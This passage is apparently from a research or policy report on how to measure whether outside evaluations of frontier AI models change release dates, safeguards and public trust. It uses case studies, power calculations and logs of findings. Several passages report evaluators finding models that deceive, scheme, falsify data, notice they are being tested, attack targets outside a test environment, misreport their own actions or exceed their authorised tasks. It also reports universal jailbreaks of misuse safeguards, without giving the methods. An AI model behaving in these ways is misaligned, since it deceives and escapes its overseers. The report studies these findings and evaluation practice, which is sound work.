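The length of a delay is hard to measure without the planned release date. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It released the model 28 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release but doesn't give the planned release date, so the delay could be shorter or longer than 28 days.

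Delay and cancellation also overlap. In late September OpenAI gave up its planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) described the release as "shelved" in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, while NDTV Profit described it as "scrapped" in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Researchers should decide in advance how to code such cases, for instance by counting a version as cancelled if it has not reached users six months after the planned date.

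Staged access can matter more than the launch date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with standard access, the model completed 2.4% of requests to build proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A simple record would show one release on one day, even though the two groups of users can do very different things with the model.

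Limits on internal use are the least visible of the six. Outsiders know about Astra's because OpenAI chose to disclose them in its card, which describes an initial period of restricted internal use, alignment tests that the model had to pass before more staff could use it, and a pause on workloads without the new safeguards.

Decision minutes would help with every row of the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes one team writing a report on the model's capabilities, a second team criticising it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then deciding which level of safeguards the model needed. An internal Safeguards Report informed OpenAI's decision to launch Astra, but the public has only a summary. Internal records like these could show whether the decision-makers had an outside result, and on what date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors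 to have access to such governance records.

Researchers need evaluators' timelines as well. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. A report's publication date is a poor substitute because the developer has usually seen the findings earlier. Researchers should also record which version the evaluator tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for a version "stated to be the representative launch candidate", which suggests that SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word.

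### When a test can change a decision

An evaluation can change a decision only if its result arrives before the choice is fixed and at least one possible result would lead to a different choice. Say that a share *t* of outside tests arrive in time and a share *a* give alarming results. If the chance of delay is *p* without an alarm and *q* after one that arrives in time, outside testing raises the overall chance of delay by

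t × a × (q − p)

If any of the three factors is zero, the tests change nothing. (The formula ignores reassuring results, which might occasionally bring a release forward.)

The usual 10 to 14 days' notice makes *t* small for thorough tests, which often need 20 business days. SecureBio had only four business days with Astra, which is an extreme case. On 1 September OpenAI said publicly that it believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so any later finding would have had to overturn a public statement within two days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

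It is also unclear which result from SecureBio would have changed the launch. OpenAI was already treating Astra as "High" risk in biology, the level below Critical, and had matching safeguards. SecureBio reported the highest score it had seen on its virology test (57.8%) and the first answer to earn full marks on its test of evading biosecurity screening. Neither result required more than the existing High safeguards. To change the launch, SecureBio would probably have had to find a serious gap in the filters or signs of Critical ability, such as helping experts create a novel threat.

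SecureBio did test the filters. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports the 82.9% figure in its card but doesn't say how low a score would have delayed the launch. The case therefore shows that an outside evaluator had very little time and that its results reached the public, but not whether 20 days would have led to a different decision.

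Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. In one scenario, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting, and 51% at the highest, included a remark that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. A test like this can change a deployment decision by revealing a problem, but a clean result is not grounds for release.

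The UK AI Security Institute got a more worrying result in its simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. OpenAI published these findings the day it released the model. It might have released Astra whatever the institute found, or it might have considered 2 in 500 low enough. Nobody outside the company can tell, because nobody had said beforehand what rate would be too high.

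### Writing the rule down first

A developer can make its decision checkable by stating before the test which results would lead to which choices. It should also say when results are due, who decides, and what happens if the evaluator cannot finish.

Take an invented developer that plans to open a model to everyone on 1 June. It asks an evaluator to spend 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many different requests, and publishes this rule:

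| Result by 25 May | Choice |
|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak found | Release on 1 June |
| Universal jailbreak found | Fix it, have the same evaluator retest, release once the model passes |
| Evaluator could not finish | Release on 1 June, with hacking tasks blocked for unvetted users |

If the evaluator reports a jailbreak and the developer releases the model on 1 June without a retest, anyone can see that the developer broke its rule. If the developer releases it on 12 June after it passes a retest, the finding delayed the release by 11 days relative to a clean result. That figure may overstate the evaluation's additional effect, since the developer's own testers might have found the same jailbreak and delayed the launch themselves. But the rule removes most of the guesswork about what the developer would have done after a different result. It also makes pointless tests easy to spot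 in advance, because an evaluation cannot affect the decision if all three rows end in "release on 1 June".

Most safety frameworks are far looser than this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Stelling and colleagues favour paired thresholds, under which a set level of risk requires a set standard of protection, and the company pauses if it can't meet the standard. Most frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

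OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is one of the easier rules to check. A model crosses it if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 fit the rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, the day after OpenAI decided it could not rule out Critical ability, it told reporters it was pausing internal work that fell short of the stricter security requirements. On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had paused earlier, and the launch followed on 3 September.

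A written rule seems to have slowed this release, but the trigger was mainly OpenAI's own testing, and OpenAI also judged whether the new safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders may have contributed, since OpenAI mentions expert assessments and the security company Irregular tested Astra before launch. A rule like this gives outside evaluators real influence only if it specifies what the developer must do about their results.

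### What followed outside findings

The best-known outside advice on whether to release a model concerns Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot, a version saved partway through training. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic released the finished model and published Apollo's advice in its system card in May 2025.

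Apollo's advice was about the snapshot, and Anthropic released a later version, so Anthropic can't be said to have ignored it. According to the card, the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the model, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a dataset out of its training. Anthropic then changed the training in several ways. It says that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen, though it is the only source for that claim. If the claim is true, Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem anyway, so Apollo shouldn't be credited with keeping the snapshot off the market. Apollo had also advised staff to stop using the snapshot internally, and only internal records could show whether they did.

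Anthropic says in the card that it has no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, and infers from its own similar scenarios that the model now behaves roughly like others on the market. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a complaint that it was strange for Anthropic to receive such a warning and not hire Apollo again. Without a retest, no Apollo result on the released version could have influenced the decision to release it.

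Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards is a better example of outside influence from the same launch. Anthropic chose those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. It lists outside red-teaming and third-party assessments among the evidence for that decision, and several outside testers told it that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. But Anthropic had also run its own trials, and it doesn't say in the card whether those alone would have led to the same choice.

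In April 2026, OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 without a proper retest by the UK institute. The institute had found a universal jailbreak of the model's hacking safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration itself. The institute's finding apparently led to a new safeguard, but there is no sign that it changed the release date or who got access.

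Many findings will never delay a release because the flaws can be fixed quickly. When the US institute CAISI found a way to attack ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A study of release dates would show no effect, even though the fix made users safer.

The clearest case of an outside finding taking a model away from users involved a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models at the time. According to Capacity, another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos 5, and officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*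 (2026) explains. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later. (A headline in Fortune, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this down, which is a reason to take dates from first-hand sources.)

The models stayed available when officials asked for a pause and went offline when they issued an order, which comes unusually close to showing the effect of one finding under two regimes. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have thought the claim weak. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. A rival's claim to officials is also very different from an independent evaluation with published methods. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI have since pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a set process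 for reviewing new models. If that process specified which findings lead to which restrictions, the effect of outside tests would be much easier to study.

A conclusive example would be a developer saying that it released a model later than planned, or limited access to it, because an evaluator reported a problem. None of these developers has said this in its account of its release. Their silence is only weak evidence that evaluators' results don't change releases, since companies have little reason to credit evaluators and may drop models that nobody outside the company has heard of.

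### Delays without an outside finding

Developers also delay models because of their own test results. OpenAI's internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on the last two points. Neither Rai nor NDTV Profit mentions a finding from outside OpenAI.

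If outside evaluators had been testing GPT-6.1 at the time, a naive study would have credited them with its cancellation. The case shows that the baseline chance of delay, *p*, is above zero, and that internal tests alone can stop a major launch. OpenAI announced the cancellation 16 days after Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, so anticipation of outside scrutiny may still have influenced the decision, though the published accounts offer no way to test this.

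### How many releases a study would need

A researcher could in principle compare delay rates with and without outside testing and ignore why each decision was made. This would require a very large number of releases.

Assume that 5% of releases slip for reasons unrelated to outside tests, that 10% of outside tests are alarming, and that an alarming result raises the chance of delay from 5% to 50%. This would be a powerful effect on any single decision. All the tests arrive in time. The overall delay rate with outside testing is then

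(0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 9.5%

Outside testing therefore raises the rate by only 4.5 percentage points, because nine tests in ten give developers no new reason to wait. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of releases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the delay rate without outside tests and p₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 0.05 and 0.095, the formula gives

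n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0860) ÷ 0.002025 ≈ 520

The study needs about 520 releases in each group, or 1,040 in total. If frontier developers together released 40 models a year, collecting the data would take 26 years, and the models and the tests would have changed radically long before then.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, none of which anyone has measured well. Each row below changes one of them.

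| Change | Delay rate with outside tests | Releases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 520 |
| Half the tests arrive too late | 7.25% | 1,780 |
| An alarm raises the chance of delay only to 25% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 10% of releases slip anyway | 14% | 1,030 |
| 20% of tests are alarming | 14% | 160 |
| An alarm always causes a delay | 14.5% | 150 |

Even in the most favourable row, a study needs 300 releases in total. Late tests are a particular problem because they dilute the effect without reducing the number of releases a researcher has to follow. A real study would also have trouble treating releases as independent, because the same few companies make most of them. If the study compared whole companies, each with 20 releases, and the correlation between releases at one company were 0.05, it would need nearly twice as many releases, about 1,010 per group.

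Measuring days of delay instead of counting delays wouldn't solve the problem. If each extra delay lasts 30 days, outside testing adds an average of 0.045 × 30 = 1.35 days per release. Launch dates also move for ordinary reasons, and if that movement has a standard deviation of 20 days, the study needs about 3,450 releases in each group.

Counting delays alone therefore cannot show whether outside evaluations change deployment decisions. With a realistic 20 releases in each group, the expected number of delays in the example is one without outside testing and about two with it. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Most of the information is in the few releases with alarming results. Comparing only those, with delay rates of 50% and 5%, would require about 12 releases in each group by the same formula, or slightly more with a method suited to such small numbers. But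 the comparison group would have to be models that also alarmed an evaluator but whose developers never learned the result.

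## Measuring changes in safeguards

A single evaluation can uncover dozens of flaws in a developer's safeguards, each with its own severity, fix and date, so researchers have far more to count than they do with releases. They can also directly compare the old and new versions of a safeguard, which is rarely possible with a release. Most safeguards are software, so a developer can keep the old version and testers can attack both.

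### Keeping a log of findings

The evidence starts with a log of the evaluator's findings. For each one, the log should show its severity, whether the developer already knew about it, what the developer did and when, and whether the fix worked when retested. The five findings below are invented.

| Finding | Severity | Did the developer know? | Response | Days to respond | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
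| A | High | No | Fixed | 1 | Passed |
| B | High | Yes, and had scheduled a fix | Fixed | 12 | Passed |
| C | High | No | Fixed | 5 | Failed against a close variant |
| D | Medium | Yes, but had no plan to fix it | Fixed | 20 | Passed |
| E | Low | No | Declined, with reasons | 9 | Not needed |

The evaluator should rate severity before the developer responds. Otherwise, either side could later downgrade the flaws that nobody fixed. Ratings sometimes change for good reasons, so the log should keep both the old and new ratings, with dates. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought two vulnerabilities it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but changed its mind after further analysis.

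To show that it already knew about a flaw, the developer needs a dated document, such as an engineering ticket, and a record of what it planned to do about it. The developer knew about finding D but had no plan to fix it, so the evaluation probably deserves credit for that fix. OpenAI's unauthorised message board was similar, since one team had noticed it weeks before anyone dealt with it properly.

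The response time runs from the day the developer receives the finding. Someone who didn't write the fix should do the retest and try close variants of the original attack. For finding C, the developer blocked the example it was shown but left the underlying flaw in place. A fix that is documented but never implemented is a worse version of the same problem. The log can also include changes to documents, such as Anthropic's revisions to its risk reports after outside review, but researchers should count these separately.

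### Uptake, additional fixes and strength

The uptake rate in the log is 80%, because the developer acted on four of the five findings. Only two of the four fixes, A and D, count as additional, because the developer would have made fix B anyway and fix C didn't work.

Neither number shows how hard the safeguard now is to break. An attacker needs only one way through, so a simple measure of strength is the time an expert would need for the easiest way that remains:

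strength = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

A filter might have five weaknesses that would take an expert 2, 3, 5, 6 and 40 hours to exploit. Fixing the four easiest to exploit would raise the filter's strength, measured by its easiest remaining weakness, from 2 hours to 40, while fixing the four hardest would leave it at 2 hours. In both cases, the uptake rate would be 80% and all four fixes would pass a retest.

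Evaluators also have to measure a safeguard's strength alongside its effect on legitimate users, because a filter that blocks every request stops misuse but is useless. OpenAI reports both for GPT-5.6 Sol's responses to biology requests, before any separate monitoring. The model handled 94.3% of the most severe test requests safely, slightly down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. But the share of benign requests that it did not wrongly refuse rose to 98.9%, from 91.7%. A study that measured only the handling of severe requests would show a small decline and miss a large gain for working scientists.

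### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests is a rare case in which both the evaluator and the developer published what happened to the recommendations. OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Once the model was released, OpenAI could not recall it or add safeguards to copies already in use. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, to test whether they would reach the "High" level of its safety framework in either area.

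METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, 6 of which it classed as high-urgency. METR read the model card as indicating that OpenAI had incorporated 9 of the 17 (53%). METR also published its own count, and the bottom row below gives the total of its figures.

| Category | High-urgency items implemented | All items implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full capabilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
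| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None recommended | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI responded to 83% of urgent items and 3 of the other 11 (27%). One would hope that a developer with limited time would prioritize this way, but the overall rate does not show this difference.

Several of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore strongly affect whether OpenAI classed it as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training data that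 more closely resembled the test, which made its simulated attacker more realistic.

The sixth urgent item was a request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI lists it among the recommendations it implemented, but METR counts it as only partially addressed because OpenAI has not published the criteria. This probably explains why OpenAI's count is 9 and METR's is 8. METR raised this again after OpenAI's paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them.

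According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) submitted 22 recommendations in total, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made only 5, yet OpenAI counts 6 more high-urgency recommendations than METR labelled. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that overlapped. OpenAI's and METR's uptake rates aren't comparable until we know how each organisation counted recommendations.

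OpenAI gives its reasons for declining three urgent items:

- A reviewer wanted it to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one across all evaluations. OpenAI had done this in part and expected little gain from doing the rest.
- A reviewer wanted ProtocolQA removed from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap.
- A reviewer wanted to know how far open models could fill in where closed models refuse. OpenAI said that its closed models already seldom refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in such tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

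These replies appear reasonable. Each one counts as a failure in an uptake rate, even though a developer that accepted every recommendation would sometimes be following bad advice.

The rate also counts large and small changes equally. For example, OpenAI built a new troubleshooting test from unpublished laboratory procedures, and it added sentences to its paper to clarify its assumptions about attackers with few resources. METR had asked for graphs showing how performance on biology and hacking tests changes as the model gets more computing time, and it marked the item as implemented after finding them for one evaluation.

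The review's scope is the biggest problem for a study of safeguards. OpenAI accepted recommendations only on drawing out dangerous capabilities and on additional evaluations, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also covered mitigations. METR made one low-priority suggestion about mitigations, which OpenAI did not adopt. The 53% is therefore an uptake rate for improvements to a test, and the review led to no known change in a safeguard. A better test could still have affected the release, but OpenAI concluded that even the adversarially trained versions of the model fell short of High.

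Recommendations also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, using data that OpenAI could obtain. This rule inflates the uptake rate by excluding the most demanding advice. If METR had held back 13 slower recommendations, and OpenAI would have adopted only one of them, the rate without the rule would have been 10 out of 30, or 33%. The rule was sensible for a company about to release a model, but it makes the result a poor guide to how OpenAI would respond to more demanding advice.

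Finally, there is no comparison to show what OpenAI would have done without METR's review. METR commented on an early draft, which OpenAI would surely have revised to some extent anyway, and two other reviewers were commenting at the same time. The differences between the draft and the published paper would be useful evidence, though they would not separate METR's influence from everyone else's. METR's post originally mentioned such differences when it discussed the criteria for High. OpenAI, which had the right to approve the post, asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but the removal left even less public evidence of the review's effect.

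### Sealed lists

If the developer and the third-party assessor each wrote down their findings before seeing the other's, there would be much less uncertainty about who found what. Each would give a dated list to a neutral party, who would open both lists together and match the entries. If Anthropic and Apollo had done this for the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, readers would not have to rely on Anthropic's statement that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" its own.

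Suppose the internal team lists 40 problems, the external team lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The external team has added 15 problems, bringing the total to 55.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many problems exist, including those that neither team found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. The external team found 10 of the 40 problems on the internal list, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all problems, its 25 findings imply a total of 100:

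estimated total = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

That would leave about 45 problems that neither team has found. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the 10 shared findings. With numbers this small, a standard 95% interval for the total number of problems, found and unfound, runs from about 60 to 130.

The formula assumes that a problem's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. This is usually false, since some flaws are easy and both teams find them. The overlap is then large for a reason that has nothing to do with how thoroughly the teams have searched, and the estimated total comes out too low. The following example produces exactly the same lists from 200 problems:

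| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Internal team finds | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| External team finds | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Both find | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Within each column, the two teams find problems independently. The internal team finds 80% of the easy problems and the external team finds half, so both teams find 8 of the same ones. Only 2 of the hard problems are found by both. A researcher who sees just the last column would estimate 100 problems in total and conclude that 45 remain, when 145 actually do. The hard problems are the most likely to remain undetected until a skilled attacker looks for them.

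Applying the formula separately to each column would give the correct totals (16 × 10 ÷ 8 = 20, and 24 × 15 ÷ 2 = 180). But someone would have to sort the problems by difficulty without being influenced by which teams found them, and an estimate based on two shared findings is extremely uncertain.

If the teams divide the work, however, the estimated total will be far too high. When one team tests the filters and the other tests the monitoring system, they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly everything. Missed matches also raise the estimate, because two teams may describe the same flaw differently. If the person comparing the lists recognises only 8 of 10 shared findings, the estimate rises from 100 to 125.

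A developer could also game the exercise by filling its list with vague worries and later claiming that it had known everything. Each entry should therefore contain enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the problem. The lists should also record how much more testing the internal team had planned, since that team might soon have found some of the 15 problems itself.

### What changed after government tests

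The best public evidence that outside findings change safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI and OpenAI met about weekly. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI says some of these led it to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain the classifiers that detect harmful content. UK AISI then tested the system again.

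Both institutes also tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models, before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes patches for some of the weaknesses they found. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than just block that attack. An uptake rate would count this restructuring as one fix, the same as a small patch.

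The institutes broadly agree with the companies. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refers readers to the companies' posts, and adds that access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped the testing. Elsewhere, AISI says its biosecurity work with the two companies found "dozens" of vulnerabilities.

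The evidence that these tests led to at least some fixes is strong, although all four organisations have reason to describe the collaboration as a success. The companies specify what they changed, which is more convincing than general praise, and it would be odd for Anthropic to claim that outsiders had forced a redesign if they hadn't.

It is much harder to say how many fixes were additional. None of the organisations has published a log, so outsiders cannot calculate even an uptake rate. OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, which might have uncovered some of the same flaws. CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent are more likely to have led to additional fixes, because OpenAI calls them novel and CAISI needed expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI to see that they were serious.

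Some evidence also suggests that the safeguards became stronger. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the full set was "substantially strengthened" during the collaboration. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. UK AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. Neither organisation published before-and-after figures, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

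### How long safeguards withstand experts

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives figures for the strength of safeguards across the industry without naming the models. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Getting past the newer system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

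This is a striking improvement, but it doesn't measure the effect of outside testing. UK AISI attributes the improvement to additional layers of safeguards and greater effort by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Some of that effort involved working with outside testers, but UK AISI doesn't try to separate their contribution. Because the systems are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the same company made both.

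The figure also comes from biology, one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. Safeguards outside biology were often much easier to break. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, outside testing could improve safeguards by getting companies to put in more effort.

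Uptake of testers' findings can diverge widely from the strength of safeguards, as it did for GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking. Four private organisations began testing the model's safeguards on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. OpenAI says that it mitigated all their findings before launch, an uptake rate of 100%. UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks of the hacking safeguards in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

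A successful retest can be falsely reassuring. In OpenAI's internal testing of the same model, the best automated attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added mitigations. This is good evidence that the mitigations worked against that attack, but little evidence of how long an expert would need to find another, which is what UK AISI was measuring.

OpenAI reports that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a broader set of hacking jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's biology tests also showed a rise in refusals, but a smaller one. But OpenAI attributes the improvement in hacking refusals to new training techniques. It cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is more robust, not as the cause of the improvement.

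Times to break safeguards are hard to compare across tests. UK AISI could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model and how its classifiers labelled each message, which real attackers can't, so its times probably understate how long an outsider would need. If a developer gives testers better access each year, the time to break its safeguards could fall even while the safeguards improve. A fair comparison would hold access, subject and the testers' skill constant, and would include failed attempts. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", and leaving it out would make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

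Side-by-side testing avoids most of these problems. The developer builds one version of a safeguard with only the fixes its own staff found or had planned, and another that adds the fixes prompted by outsiders. New testers then attack one version each, without knowing which they have. If the first version typically takes 5 hours to break and the second takes 9, the outside findings added about 4 hours. This comes unusually close to observing both Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes with and without the evaluation. The main remaining assumption is that the developer's staff would not have found more flaws if they had not expected an outside evaluation.

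The companies already have most of what this experiment would require. Anthropic gave the government testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, and OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that UK AISI could test the others. The experiment would mainly need more testers, because how long one expert takes depends a good deal on luck.

### Public naming and disclosure

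The institutes reported most of these flaws privately. Earlier researchers studied facial analysis and ordinary software to see whether companies fix more flaws, or fix them faster, when the public finds out.

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) audited commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It named three companies whose programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three again, along with two other companies. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

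| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The average error rate at the named companies fell from 30% to 7.5%, while the other two companies averaged 27% at the second audit. All three named companies improved substantially in a short time, and public embarrassment was plausibly a major reason.

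However, nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed at the time of the first audit, which seriously weakens the comparison. If their error rates also started at 30%, they improved by 3 percentage points, and being named would appear to have cut errors by about 19 points more. If they started at 45%, they improved by 18 points without being named, and the apparent effect shrinks to about 4 points. The sample is also very small. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, and the named companies knew what kind of test they had failed, so some of their improvement may have been specific to that test.

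The evidence on software comes from many more cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) examined how quickly companies patched known vulnerabilities. It estimated that public disclosure made a patch nearly 2.5 times as likely at any given moment. It also found that companies responded faster to more severe flaws, as OpenAI seems to have done with METR's recommendations.

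If a flaw has a 1% chance of being patched on any given day, the average wait for a patch is 100 days, and the chance of a patch within 30 days is 26%. If disclosure raises the daily chance by a factor of 2.5, to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days and the chance of a patch within 30 days rises to 53%.

The estimate is less certain because disclosure isn't random. People may be quicker to publish a flaw that attackers are already using, and the company would hurry to fix such a flaw in any case. They may also wait to publish until they know a patch is nearly ready. Either habit would make disclosure look more effective than it is.

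The result may not carry over fully to AI. OpenAI fixed CAISI's findings within one business day of a private report, so publicity could hardly have made the fix faster. Public disclosure probably matters more for flaws that are expensive to fix or whose fixes make a product less useful, because developers have more reason to delay those fixes. It is least useful for open-weight models because, as UK AISI points out, developers can't patch weaknesses in a model they no longer host. Publishing an attack on gpt-oss would therefore help attackers without leading to a fix for the copies people already have.

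## Measuring changes in public trust

A published finding also reaches people who can't fix the flaw but must decide whether to use the model. Supporters of third-party assurance hope it will help these people decide well. Several research teams have tested whether a certificate changes people's trust in an AI system, with results ranging from a very large gain to none. Most of these experiments measure whether trust rose, which is the wrong test if some systems don't deserve trust.

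### Trust in what?

"Trust in AI" covers at least four attitudes, and a single report can change them in different directions. For example, Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Reading that advice could lower someone's trust in the model, raise their trust in Apollo, and either raise or lower their trust in Anthropic, which made the model but also published the advice. A survey with questions only about "AI" would probably miss these separate changes.

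| Trust in | A question that measures it | How a critical report might change it |
|---|---|---|
| The product | How far would you rely on this model's answers? | Lower it |
| The developer | How far do you trust this company to fix serious problems? | Lower it, or raise it if the company published the report itself |
| The evaluator | How far do you trust this body to report what it finds? | Raise it, as a sign of independence |
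| AI in general | How far do you trust AI systems? | Lower it slightly, if at all |

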